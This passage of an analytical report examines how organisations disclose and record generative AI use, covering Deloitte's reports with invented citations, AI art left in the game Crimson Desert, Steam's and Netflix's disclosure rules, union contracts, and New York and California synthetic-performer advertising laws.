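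Deloitte Canada said that "AI was not used to write the report" but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". It stood by its recommendations and promised corrections. This statement is slightly more informative than the Australian disclosure because it connects AI with the citations, but it doesn't identify which ones. The claim that the findings were unaffected is also harder to accept here. According to the Independent, the report drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from the made-up papers, so removing a paper ought to mean redoing the analysis. Tech Newsday reports in *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm's AI citation errors* that the premier demanded accountability and the province began reviewing the use of AI in its procurement.

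### Australia's new contract terms

Australia has since changed the forms its agencies use to hire consultants. The Department of Finance said in an email about the new templates that an agency must now either consent to a supplier's use of AI or rule it out. If it consents, the supplier must describe which systems it will use, how and to what extent. The contract then requires the supplier to use only systems the agency has approved, to "conduct quality assurance checks on AI System outputs" and to "retain detailed records of the use of the AI Systems".

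These terms were part of the panel's standard procedure by July 2026. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) tells agencies that a supplier "must provide information in its response about its proposed use of AI systems". It also warns that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive. The government's AI plan for the public service adds a clause making consultants fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used in their development or delivery", as quoted in Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*.

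Agencies can also draw on model clauses from the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the government on technology. Clause 1.1.1, which DDG quotes in a commentary, requires a seller to "obtain the Buyer's prior written approval" before using AI. Another clause bans listed systems anywhere in the seller's supply chain, so the seller must control its subcontractors too. But the law firm Mallesons points out in its guide, *The DTA's model AI clauses*, that the duty to provide records applies only while the seller is using AI for the buyer, and it advises buyers to consider a duty that lasts longer. Deloitte's errors came to light seven weeks after the date on its report.

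Under the new panel terms, using MyAssist without approval would have breached Deloitte's contract as well as its internal policy. That gives an agency firmer grounds for asking questions and demanding money back. It is less certain that the terms would have kept the invented sources out. Deloitte already had staff training, a review process for AI output and a policy of telling clients about AI use. Its staff also seem to have regarded the citation work as formatting, which a supplier might leave out of its list of proposed AI uses. The new records are organised by system, so even a complete record could show that MyAssist had processed the footnotes without showing whether anyone had opened the sources.

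### The four questions

Deloitte needed the employment department's agreement before using AI to analyse code, and the firm's own policy required it to tell the client about other uses. Deloitte had no comparable duty to the public. The new terms give the client a contractual right to know, but suppliers keep the detailed records themselves.

The department checked the citations itself once the errors were public, but it could not independently check Deloitte's account of how the errors arose, because MyAssist runs in the firm's private cloud and its prompts and responses are confidential. An agency that wants to test a supplier's records would need access to the prompts and responses.

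The missing disclosure had consequences for Deloitte. Rishniw demanded the final instalment back because of the report's quality and because the firm had not followed its policy on telling clients about AI. By December 2025 the partner responsible was leaving and the department's head believed that Deloitte had disciplined staff, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The Department of Finance had asked every agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year about the firm's work. It was still investigating whether Deloitte had breached the supplier code of conduct, which could lead to further repayments. Even so, the firm had so far kept more than three-quarters of its fee, while the newspapers' freelancer lost his client.

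Welfare recipients had the most at stake. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, hundreds of thousands of them face payment suspensions each year. They had no claim on Deloitte, which stated in its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) that it accepted "no duty of care" to anyone but the government. Yet the report was useful to them, and ACOSS cited it in calling for an end to the suspensions. Its invented sources gave opponents an easy reason to dismiss it. To defend the findings about the software, recipients needed evidence that the faulty citations had come from a different use of AI. Deloitte had given the Department of Finance that explanation in a letter marked "confidential", a month before the corrected report appeared.

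## AI-generated art left in the game Crimson Desert

The AI-generated paintings in the video game *Crimson Desert* dated from early in its production, whereas Deloitte's staff added the invented sources to their report shortly before delivering it. The game's developer, the South Korean studio Pearl Abyss, says it always meant to replace the paintings. It missed some, and players found them within days of the game's release in March 2026.

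### Paintings in the finished game

*Crimson Desert* is a fantasy game in which players freely explore a very large world, so they have time to examine the art on its walls. ScreenHub's *Crimson Desert dev launches audit after players discover GenAI artwork in game* describes a painting of a battle in which men seem to melt into horses and legs turn into rock. Kotaku (2026) also described smudged faces and repeated antisemitic caricatures.

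Pearl Abyss apologised on Sunday 22 March. It said its artists had used "experimental AI generative tools" to try out the tone and atmosphere of some 2D props. The art and development teams were supposed to review and replace the results, but some were "unintentionally included in the final release", as quoted in VGC's *Crimson Desert developer apologizes for ‘accidental’ inclusion of AI art* (2026). The studio took full responsibility, admitted that it should have disclosed its use of AI, and promised a "comprehensive audit" of every asset in the game (any file, such as a picture, a sound or a 3D model).

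By then the game's page on Steam, an online shop for PC games, had an AI notice. According to Engadget's *Crimson Desert developer apologizes and promises to replace AI-generated art* (2026), the notice said that the studio had used AI "in a supplementary capacity during the creation of some 2D prop assets" and had later replaced those assets. Some of them were still visible in the game at that point.

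The audit's visible result was a patch about a week after the apology. Push Square (2026) compared old and new paintings and reported that the studio had removed the AI assets, though players needed some time to confirm it. Pearl Abyss does not seem to have published an audit report, a list of the files or even a count, so outsiders can see that the notorious paintings are gone but not how widely the studio searched. MobileSyrup (2026) mentions separate accusations that the studio used AI for the German and Spanish translations. Pearl Abyss had promised to audit "in-game assets", but it is unclear whether that included the text.

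The claim that the paintings were placeholders is also hard to verify. PC Gamer's *Crimson Desert team apologizes after players find AI art in the game* points out that Ubisoft and the French studio Sandfall Interactive had given much the same explanation for AI art in their own games. The mistake may be common, or studios may give this explanation because it is the least embarrassing one. The quick replacement of the paintings is consistent with both possibilities. A dated production record that listed the paintings for replacement before any player complained would be much better evidence.

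### What Steam requires

Since January 2024, Valve, which owns Steam, has required developers to describe their use of generative AI in a content survey before releasing a game. Valve shows much of this description on the game's store page. Valve's developer documentation, *Content Survey*, originally covered anything made with AI tools during development, including art, code and sound.

Valve narrowed Steam's AI disclosure rule in January 2026. Developers now have to declare AI-generated content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", as well as AI content in marketing, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. They don't have to declare coding assistants and similar tools that only save time. The current documentation lists artwork, sound, narrative and translation as examples of content to declare, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes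 Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). Developers must also declare content that AI generates during play, and explain how they stop the AI from producing anything illegal.

Under the narrower rule, a studio must declare an AI placeholder only if it is still in the finished game, so the studio has to know what the game contains to answer correctly. If Pearl Abyss believed that its artists had replaced every painting, it could have left the AI section blank in good faith. Valve is stricter about sexual and violent material, which developers must disclose if it is anywhere in the files they upload, even if players can't reach it.

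Valve's staff compare the survey with the game and its store page before release. In November 2026 the company said that this includes checking whether developers have properly disclosed AI use. Its reviewers can ask for changes, but they are unlikely to examine every painting in a game this size, or to recognise an AI-generated one that has no obvious faults. They are also short of time. VGC's *Steam says it's 'running behind' when reviewing pre-release games* (2026) reports that reviews that normally take three to five days were taking up to 12 business days, and that some submitted games had never been run through Steam.

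Valve's documentation lists no penalty for a missing AI declaration. Customers can report a game, and Valve may then investigate. Developers also warrant in their distribution agreement that a game contains nothing illegal or infringing and matches its marketing, but an undeclared AI-generated painting that copies no one's work wouldn't obviously breach that warranty. The most likely consequence is having to add the notice late, as Pearl Abyss did. VGC's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* calls the disclosures voluntary, although Valve requires them.

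Many developers do comply. A community count in CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) found notices on about half of the games released in October 2026, up from 1.7% in January 2024. People disagree about whether the notices hurt sales. Tim Sweeney, who runs the rival Epic Games Store, says they make it much harder for a game to succeed. *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026) reports that games with a notice average fewer positive reviews, but also that small studios account for most of the growth in notices. Small studios' games may get fewer positive reviews anyway, so the comparison doesn't show that the notices are the cause. Still, a developer who believes Sweeney has a reason not to disclose AI use and little reason to fear a penalty from Valve.

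### How an asset register could have caught the paintings

An asset register is a list of a production's files, with the origin and status of each. For one of the paintings, an entry might have looked like this (the details are hypothetical):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | tavern_painting_014, with its hash |
| Origin | Image generator, version and prompt |
| Status | Temporary |
| Owner | Lead prop artist |
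| Replace by | 1 September 2025 |
| Used in | Two taverns and a castle hall |
| Replacement | Empty until an artist delivers the final painting |
| Approved by | Empty until the art director signs off |

The artist creates the entry when saving the picture. The owner is responsible for replacing the picture, and the date lets a producer remind the owner while there is still time to paint a replacement. When the studio assembles a version for release, a script looks up every file in it. If any file still has the status "temporary", the script stops the process and displays the owner's name.

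Valve already uses a check of this kind for other faults. Since November 2026, developers cannot submit a game for review until someone has run it through Steam for at least five minutes. Steam measures the playing time, so Valve does not rely on the developer's word.

A script that looks for temporary files has an obvious weakness, which is that it only finds the ones somebody has tagged. An AI painting without a tag looks to the script like any finished painting. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a studio makes 200 temporary paintings and its artists remember to tag each one 98% of the time. The chance that all 200 have a tag is

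0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or less than 2%. On average, four paintings would pass the check unnoticed. For a 90% chance of catching every one, the artists would have to remember about 99.95% of the time. This assumes that each lapse is independent. In reality, one artist who never heard about the rule might be behind all of them.

The same problem arises when someone crops a tagged painting and saves it under a new name, because the new file has a different hash and no entry in the register. The register therefore needs to record which file each copy was made from. Ideally the editing software would do this, because people forget to.

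A safer design reverses the rule, so that the script stops for any file without a recorded approval. A forgotten tag then delays the release instead of letting the painting through. This takes more work because someone has to approve every file in the game, and a producer close to a deadline may be tempted to approve thousands at once. The design also can't detect a generated picture that an artist has recorded as hand-painted.

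Kotaku reported that some critics suggested a simpler approach, which was to use placeholders that nobody could mistake for finished work, such as bright green blocks marked "DO NOT USE". These would have worked without any register, but they wouldn't have shown an art director the atmosphere of a room, which Pearl Abyss says was the purpose of the paintings. A generated picture with a thick warning printed across it would have shown the atmosphere, and any tester who walked into the tavern would have seen the warning.

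Pearl Abyss promised in March to strengthen its internal processes, but it has not said publicly whether it now keeps such a register. It will have more to track, because it is expanding AI "throughout our entire development pipeline", according to its latest earnings letter, as GamesRadar+'s *Despite Crimson Desert's AI backlash, Pearl Abyss is now implementing the tech* reported in November 2026.

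### An outside vendor and a withdrawn prize

The first tag is even easier to lose when another company makes the picture. In January 2024 Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, posted a promotional image from an outside vendor that showed some cards in an old-fashioned interior. Viewers suspected AI because of odd details in the background. The company replied that humans had made the image. A few days later it withdrew the denial and said that the image included output from AI components of standard tools such as Photoshop.

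Wizards had already told its card artists not to use generative AI in final products. After the incident, it said it would also reconsider how it worked with vendors on marketing images. It accepted responsibility for the picture instead of leaving the vendor to take the blame. But it had publicly vouched for how the vendor worked, apparently without a record it could check. A register at Wizards would have helped only if the vendor had entered the origin of each part of the image, and a designer who thinks of generative fill as ordinary retouching might not have mentioned it. Signed edit histories such as C2PA Content Credentials could supply that information automatically if the vendor's software creates them.

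The recipient of a declaration can act on it, as the Indie Game Awards did with Sandfall's game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. The awards named it Game of the Year and best debut in December 2025, then took both prizes back within days. According to the organisers' statement, Sandfall's representatives had agreed when they entered the game that its development involved no generative AI, but on the day of the ceremony the studio confirmed that it had used some. The AI art consisted of placeholder textures, the images that cover surfaces in a game, and Sandfall had replaced them within days of the game's release in April 2025. The organisers acknowledged this but still disqualified the game.

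The awards' rule covered the whole of development, so removing the textures did not make the earlier statement true, though that may look harsh for a few textures that most players never saw. Steam's current rule would have required a declaration only because the textures were still there at release. If an artist had replaced them before release, the same production record would have supported a "no" to Valve and a "yes" to the awards. A studio that records only what is in the finished game can't answer both. Netflix's rules for its production partners make a similar distinction between temporary and final material.

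The organisers had no better means of checking than Valve does. They relied on what Sandfall told them, and later learned from Sandfall itself that it was wrong. Unlike Valve, they had stated a condition in advance and had something they could take away.

### The four questions

Pearl Abyss had to complete Valve's survey accurately, and Valve shows players much of what developers write in it. There is no public information on whether the studio's artists had to give their managers any record of the tools they used, although the accuracy of both the survey and the information shown to players depended on it.

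Valve could compare the survey with the game but not with the studio's working files. Players were better able to spot the AI-generated paintings because there were many players and the paintings had obvious flaws, such as melting horses. A painting without such flaws could have stayed in the game indefinitely, and this kind of check will work less often as image generators improve.

Because of the missing notice, Pearl Abyss had to apologize and repaint some of the art. Push Square judged that the game's reputation wasn't notably damaged, and Valve is not known to have imposed any penalty. Sandfall, by contrast, lost two prizes over what seems to have been a smaller lapse. Pearl Abyss didn't publicly blame an individual artist, unlike King Features, which dropped its freelancer.

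Mike Ybarra, a former head of the game company Blizzard, asked why Pearl Abyss should apologise when every game will soon contain AI. One reason is the antisemitic caricatures, which would have been just as offensive if a person had painted them. Players could complain about them without an AI-use record, but someone would need the studio's file list to find other pictures from the same batch. An illustrator who thought one of the paintings copied their work would want to know which generator made it and from what prompt. The notice on Steam contains neither, and if Pearl Abyss has kept that information, it has not published it.

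## Netflix's rules for production partners

In August 2025 Netflix published *Using Generative AI in Content Production*, a guide for the production companies, filmmakers and effects vendors that make its programmes. It asks them to report AI use while they are still planning it, whereas Valve and the Indie Game Awards asked game studios about work they had already done. For some uses, Netflix's partners must wait for written approval.

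A month earlier, Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, had told analysts that a collapsing building in *The Eternaut*, an Argentinian science-fiction series, was the first finished generative AI footage in a Netflix original. He said it took a tenth of the usual time, according to StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production*. *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) reports that partners had used generative AI on 300 titles in 2026 by mid-July, mostly in post-production, the editing and effects work that follows filming.

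### What partners must report

Netflix expects partners to tell their contact at the company about "any intended use" of generative AI. They then judge their own plans against five principles, which TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes in full. In paraphrase:

1. The output does not copy recognisable features of material the production doesn't own, or infringe copyright.
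2. The tool does not store, reuse or train on what the production puts in or gets out.
3. Where possible, the tool runs in a secure business environment.
4. The generated material is temporary and not part of what the partner delivers.
5. AI does not replace or generate performances, or work covered by a union contract, without consent.

A partner who can confidently answer "yes" to all five principles may only need to mention the plan to Netflix. Anyone who answers "no" or "unsure" to any of them has to ask first. The wording was the same in November 2025, when the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the principles on his blog.

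Designers would probably often answer "unsure" to the first principle, because they rarely know what a tool was trained on. A very cautious designer would therefore escalate almost every image. Netflix presumably doesn't want that, since it tells partners that most low-risk uses won't need legal review.

Netflix requires partners to get written approval if AI output includes final deliverables, a performer's likeness, personal data or other people's intellectual property. Uses that need approval include putting an unreleased script into an AI tool, training a model on an artist's past work without clearance, and generating a main character or a setting central to the story. Partners also need approval to change an actor's lip movements to fit new dialogue, or to fabricate news footage that viewers could mistake for real. The guide is slightly inconsistent about final deliverables. Netflix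 writes in the introduction that written approval "will be required", but under the principles that it "may be required".

TVBEurope notes that the same standards apply to every stage of a custom workflow that a vendor builds from several tools. Suppose a vendor generates a city with one tool, sharpens it with a second and animates it with a third. If the sharpening tool is on a free plan that trains on uploads, the workflow fails the second principle, however careful the vendor was with the generator. Netflix leaves the production company to assess the vendor, so what Netflix knows about the third tool depends on what the vendor and the production company report.

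### A harbour outside the window

Suppose a detective series has an office set with a large window. In March the production designer generates a night view of a harbour and pastes it into a mock-up so the director can plan the lighting. She tells her Netflix contact that the picture is temporary. By August the effects budget is nearly gone, everyone has got used to the harbour, and the editor leaves it in the finished episode.

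| Principle | Mock-up in March | Finished episode in August |
|---|---|---|
| Copies nothing | Yes, after an image search | The same answer, but now with a worldwide audience |
| Tool doesn't keep or train on data | Yes | Yes |
| Secure environment | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary | Yes | **No** |
| No union work replaced without consent | Yes | Unsure, if an artist would normally have painted the view |

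The fourth answer alone means that the production company must now get Netflix's written approval before it delivers the episode. Netflix's lawyers would want to know the tool, its licence terms, the prompt, any reference pictures and what a person changed afterwards. They could then accept the harbour, ask an artist to rework it or insist on a replacement.

The harbour's role in the story also matters. Netflix wants partners to tell it early about anything generated for the screen, and Marketing Mind reports that even background items may need review if they contribute to the story. A blurred view that nobody mentions might count as incidental, like a historical document glimpsed on a wall. If the detective sees a ship burning in the harbour, Netflix expects legal review and meaningful human work in the final version. It isn't clear whether an incidental picture needs written approval, so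 a sensible producer would ask.

The designer's report was true in March and became false in August, although nobody lied. Netflix asks about intended use, but the editor may not have thought of leaving the harbour in as a use of AI. Pearl Abyss says much the same thing happened to its temporary paintings. The obvious remedy is to ask again at a fixed point, such as when the effects vendor hands over its final list of shots, but the guide doesn't set one.

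### Why a studio wants to know

A studio that sells or licenses a programme has to show a chain of title, the documents proving that it owns or has licensed everything in the programme. In Luminate's *Why Gen AI in Content Production Poses Legal Risks to Studios* (2025), Scott Mann, who co-runs the film technology company Flawless, compares AI-generated footage to music. He says no producer would release a programme with an uncleared song, because producers "have to warrant they have the license to sell it".

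Using a model trained only on licensed pictures reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. According to Luminate, model licences seldom state which uses the contributors agreed to. The studio's lawyers can use a record naming the tool to find the right licence, but they may not find those terms in it. In late 2025 most big studios were limiting generative AI to temporary material and to changes to existing footage, such as making an actor look younger. The harbour began as temporary material but ended up outside both categories.

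Performers' consent is another reason. Netflix requires "explicit and documented consent" before anyone makes a digital version of a real performer. The simplest reason is confidentiality. If someone pastes an unreleased script into a tool that trains on its inputs, disclosing the AI use later will not get the script back.

Copyright registration also matters, because owners of US works generally need it before they can sue over copying. US copyright law protects only what people create. Under guidance that the US Copyright Office issued in March 2023, applicants must disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial, exclude it from their claim and briefly explain what the human authors contributed. The studio could still register the detective episode as a whole, but it would probably have to exclude an AI-generated harbour that fills the window for several scenes, and it can't do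 that without knowing that the harbour is AI-generated.

If an applicant omits the disclosure, the Office may cancel the registration. A court may also disregard the registration, but only if the applicant knew the information was wrong and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. A single AI-generated background in an episode otherwise made by people would be very unlikely to meet the second condition, but the risk is greater for a work made mostly with AI.

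Under the knowledge requirement, a studio that never asked its vendors about AI may have a better excuse for an inaccurate application than one that asked, received the answer and forgot to pass it on. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that an honest mistake of fact or law can excuse an inaccurate one. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which limits the advantage. And a studio that doesn't ask still can't stop others from copying only the harbour.

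### What studios must tell writers and actors

Under the guide, information travels from the people doing the work to Netflix. Contracts with the Hollywood unions send some of it back.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first AI terms in the 2023 contract that ended a 148-day strike (DLA Piper, 2023). A company must tell a writer if any material it gives them is AI-generated or contains AI-generated text. The current contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps the 2023 protections. Each company must also meet with the guild at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss its current and planned use of AI (WGA, 2026).

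The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has a contract that runs from July 2026 to June 2030. WAND, a local broadcaster, reports that about 19% of eligible members voted and that more than 90% of votes were in favour. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the contract's AI terms, some of which concern consent more than disclosure. From July 2027, for example, producers starting a new film or series will need an actor's consent before using a digital replica to dub the performance into another language.

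| Event | Who must hear about it | What the studio can keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| A writer receives AI-generated material | That writer | AI use in material the writer never receives |
| A studio uses or plans to use AI generally | WGA, at meetings it requests | The guild may have to keep the details confidential |
| A studio asks to scan an actor for a digital replica | The actor, who must consent | Its business reason, unless someone asks |
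| A producer wants an AI-generated character in a human role | SAG-AFTRA, before bargaining | Little, because the producer has to justify the choice |
| A studio sells a licence to train a public AI system on scripts or performances | The union concerned, in writing | Training by the studio or an affiliated company |

The contract term covering AI-generated characters has the strongest consequences. The union wanted producers to pay a human actor's equivalent earnings into a fund, but the studios refused. Instead, a producer must show that the character adds "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the two sides did not define that phrase. If the union thinks a producer has broken the terms, it can go to arbitration and seek more than an actor's lost pay. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland,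 expects the process to take about a month, and a producer with a shooting schedule may well hire an actor to avoid it.

The duty to report training licences has a large gap because it covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies for AI systems that the public can use. Netflix bought InterPositive, the actor Ben Affleck's film technology company, in March 2026. If Netflix trained InterPositive's tools on its own programmes, it apparently would not have to notify either union in writing. The WGA could raise the matter at one of its meetings. Its contract also preserves its right under federal labour law to seek information "necessary and relevant" to enforcing the AI terms. That information could in principle include approvals that Netflix keeps on file.

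Neither contract would help the artist who might have painted the harbour. Writers and actors, including the actor standing in front of the window, don't have to be told about the harbour.

### Approval before the work or disclosure after it

Advance approval has a clear advantage when nobody can undo the harm. A leaked script can't be made secret again, an actor whose face has been used to deliver new lines can only object afterwards, and an artist who didn't get the job has lost the fee. The advantage is smaller for the harbour picture, which Netflix could replace after release, much as Pearl Abyss replaced its paintings. However, the work would cost more by then, and a photographer might already have a claim.

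Netflix also gives partners a better reason to be honest than King Features gave its freelancer, who would have had to admit breaking a ban. A designer who reports a mock-up will probably hear that it is fine. But honesty becomes harder near the end of production, when the picture is already in the episode and reporting it could delay delivery.

Here is a rough way to see the problem, with invented numbers. Suppose waiting for approval costs the production company $5,000 a day for three days, and that it would lose $200,000 if Netflix discovered an unreported picture. A company thinking only of money would report the harbour if the chance of discovery were higher than

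15,000 / 200,000 = 7.5%

For an unremarkable background, the chance might well be lower than that. If Netflix answered within half a day, the wait would cost $2,500 and the threshold would fall to 1.25%. A penalty would have to make the loss six times as large to have the same effect. Fast answers to routine questions may therefore encourage honesty more than tough contract terms. Netflix has taken a step in that direction with a chart, described by Cineuropa, that sorts common uses by risk.

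Mark Lezama, a copyright litigator at Knobbe Martens, thinks the guide can reduce Netflix's legal and reputational risk, but that its effect depends on whether partners comply. Most of the cases that require approval involve things that could get Netflix sued or embarrass it, which supports his first point. An actor still benefits from a consent rule, even if Netflix adopted it to avoid a lawsuit.

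A more serious objection is that Netflix decides whether to allow uses of AI that it profits from. Sarandos told investors in July 2026 that 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment*, a documentary series, had been produced "twice as fast and at half the cost". Netflix warns partners against footage that viewers could mistake for real events, and a historical documentary is a harder test of that warning than a detective series. Netflix may have applied it well, but the guide gives nobody outside the company a right to see how it decided, and Netflix doesn't seem to have published how many requests it receives or refuses.

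Advance approval probably prevents harm when Netflix shares the interests of the person who could be harmed, as it usually does with leaks and lawsuits. When AI saves Netflix money at the expense of a viewer or an artist, the union contracts are better protection, but they don't cover everyone. StreamTV Insider points out that Netflix operates in 190 countries, many of them outside the Hollywood unions' contracts. An actor in a country without that coverage may have only Netflix's own consent rule and whatever protection local law provides.

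### The four questions

A production partner must give Netflix a record of its AI use, and in practice vendors must give one to the partner. Netflix has narrower duties to the Copyright Office, performers and the unions. The guide doesn't require anyone to tell viewers about AI use.

Netflix can ask a partner for working files, but the guide describes no routine inspection. Netflix may have logs to consult if the designer made the harbour with a tool under one of its own business agreements, but it has little except her word if she used a private account. The principle about secure tools, which is meant to protect scripts and footage, could therefore also make the reports easier to check.

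Netflix names no penalty in the guide for a false or missing report. The partner might have to replace the picture at its own expense, lose future work or, depending on its contract, cover Netflix's losses. A partner with written approval is in a better position because it can show that Netflix knew about the harbour and accepted it. A photographer suing Netflix over the picture could also use that approval as evidence.

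The photographer would probably need a lawsuit to get the record. If the studio registered the episode properly, the public registration would mention the AI-generated material it excluded, but not the tool or the prompt. Actors have a much better route when a producer replaces them with an AI-generated character, because the producer must notify their union beforehand and the union can take the dispute to an arbitrator.

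## New York's advertising law and agency contracts

The actors' contract requires notice to SAG-AFTRA, but not to viewers, when films and series use AI-generated characters. Since 9 June 2026, New York has required advertisers to tell the audience when a performer on screen is not a real person, if the advertiser knows this. This knowledge requirement matters for AI-use records because a client usually learns how its agency made an advertisement only if someone tells it.

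### Who counts as a synthetic performer

The rule is in section 396-b of the state's General Business Law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital figure, created or modified with generative AI or "a software algorithm", that gives the impression of a human performance but not by any identifiable person. This includes an invented model but not a digital copy of a famous runner, although New York has other laws about using a person's likeness. The law also doesn't cover AI-generated products, backgrounds or scenery, according to *AI Actors, Real Penalties*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

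In the hypothetical shoe advertisement, the freelancer's coastline would therefore need no label. But if the brand also commissioned an online video and the studio generated the runner instead of filming one, the runner would be a synthetic performer.

The definition includes the phrase "software algorithm", so it can also cover a digital human made with traditional visual effects software, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). A studio could truthfully declare that it used no AI and still deliver a performer that needs a label, and a form that covers only AI use would miss it. It is also unclear whether the law applies to extras in a crowd or a hand modelling a watch. Mon (2026), in *NY “Synthetic Performer” Law Goes into Effect*, finds no exception for either and reports that many companies plan to label both to be safe.

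The law exempts audio advertisements and those that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. It also exempts advertisements for films, programmes, video games and similar works, if the synthetic performer appears in a way consistent with the work. Newspapers, broadcasters, billboard owners and other media that merely carry an advertisement have no duty under the law.

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* notes that the legislature did not define what one violation is. Suppose the shoe brand runs 200 versions of its video, all with the same unlabelled runner. If the whole campaign is one violation, the brand owes $1,000. If each version is a violation, it owes

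1,000 + 199 × 5,000 = $996,000

The legislature also didn't specify who would enforce the law. Lawyers expect the state attorney general to enforce it under general powers, but the office doesn't appear to have announced any case in the law's first four months. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the American Association of Advertising Agencies had opposed the bill for "injecting compliance uncertainty into the advertising process". The open question about penalties suggests that this concern had some merit.

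### The duty depends on what the advertiser knows

The duty falls on a person "engaged in the business of dealing in any property or service" who produces or creates an advertisement for that property or service and has "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer. The shoe brand fits the first part of this description because it sells shoes. ArentFox Schiff thinks the words could also include an agency that helps to make the advertisement. Loeb & Loeb's *Will There Be a New York Law Requiring Disclosure of AI Use* (2025), written before the governor signed the bill, places liability on the advertiser or the business commissioning the work. This reading seems closer to the text, since the agency sells advertising services and the video advertises shoes. If a court agreed, the video could run unlabelled without anyone breaking the law when the agency knew the runner was synthetic but the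 brand didn't, because the agency doesn't sell the shoes and the brand lacked actual knowledge.

A supplier's record can therefore create the client's legal duty. Here is how the brand might stand in five versions of the story:

| What happens before the video runs | Must the brand label the runner? |
|---|---|
| The marketing manager reads the studio's declaration | Yes |
| The declaration sits unread in the manager's inbox | Uncertain |
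| The agency receives the declaration and does not pass it on | Probably not, unless the agency's knowledge counts as the brand's |
| Nobody asks and nobody tells | Probably not |
| The manager suspects the truth and asks the agency not to put it in writing | Probably yes |

The last answer comes from the doctrine of deliberate ignorance, also called wilful blindness. In the leading US case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated the company as knowing about the patent. Under the court's test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, so carelessness is not enough.

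Under that test, a brand is probably safe if it never thought to ask about the runner, but probably not if it noticed that the studio billed for no actor and then struck the AI question off the agency's delivery form. Most clients will fall somewhere between these cases, and an investigator would have trouble proving what a marketing manager believed.

A declaration that was received but not read is a harder case. In *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), a pension law case, the Supreme Court held that a worker who had received investment documents but did not remember reading them did not necessarily have "actual knowledge" of their contents. It added that courts may infer knowledge from the circumstances and that deliberate ignorance still counts as knowledge. For the third row of the table, the relevant rule is that New York courts generally presume that a company knows what its agents learn while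 acting for it. Whether an advertising agency is such an agent depends on its contract and the task, and a brand could argue that knowledge presumed from its agent isn't "actual". None of these cases concerned section 396-b, and the two Supreme Court decisions interpreted federal law, so a New York court could rule differently.

McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* advises companies to keep vendor disclosures and review records "relevant to whether the company had actual knowledge". This is sensible legal advice, but the records could be most useful to a brand when they show that nobody told it a performer was synthetic. They would then protect the brand while the audience still believed the performer was real. Keeping them is also risky, because they may include an email that proves the brand knew.

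### California's law has no knowledge test

On 16 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's version, SB 1050, at the headquarters of SAG-AFTRA, which sponsored the bill. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026), presents the law as protection for both performers and consumers. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), leaves out actual knowledge.

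| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 9 June 2026 | Presumably 1 January 2027 |
| Must the advertiser know? | Yes | SB 1050 contains no such condition |
| Technology | Generative AI or a software algorithm | Generative AI only |
| Role of the performer | Apparently any | Prominent, such as demonstrating the product |
| Voice alone | Exempt | Covered, including off-camera narration |
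| Label | No set wording | "No human performer is depicted", or similar |
| Media that carry the advertisement | Exempt | Must remove it once served with a court order |

A breach of SB 1050 is also a breach of California's general false advertising law, section 17500 of the Business and Professions Code. That older section covers statements that the advertiser knew, or with reasonable care should have known, were untrue or misleading. A brand might therefore argue that a court should apply the same test to synthetic performers. The argument wouldn't help a brand that never asked the studio whether a performer was real, because reasonable care would probably require at least that.

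California's approach gives clients a much better reason to collect records. But a small retailer whose agency lied to it could break the law there in good faith, while the same retailer would not be liable in New York. A statutory standard of reasonable care would have dealt with both problems by protecting a client that asked and received a false answer, but not one that avoided asking.

### What clients ask of their agencies

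Advertisers have known little about their suppliers' use of AI. *Uncovering agency use of generative AI* (HispanicAd, July 2024) reported findings from the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), whose members are mostly large multinationals. Only 3% of brands were fully aware of how their partners used generative AI on their behalf, and 8% had policies on it. *Eighty percent of brands have concerns about agency use of GenAI* (Robitaille, September 2024) reported a WFA survey of 48 companies. Eighty percent of the brands worried about their agencies' use of AI, but only 36% had set terms for it and 29% had revised their agency contracts. Another 55% planned to review their contracts. Their main motives were data governance, ownership of the results, and adding warranties and indemnities.

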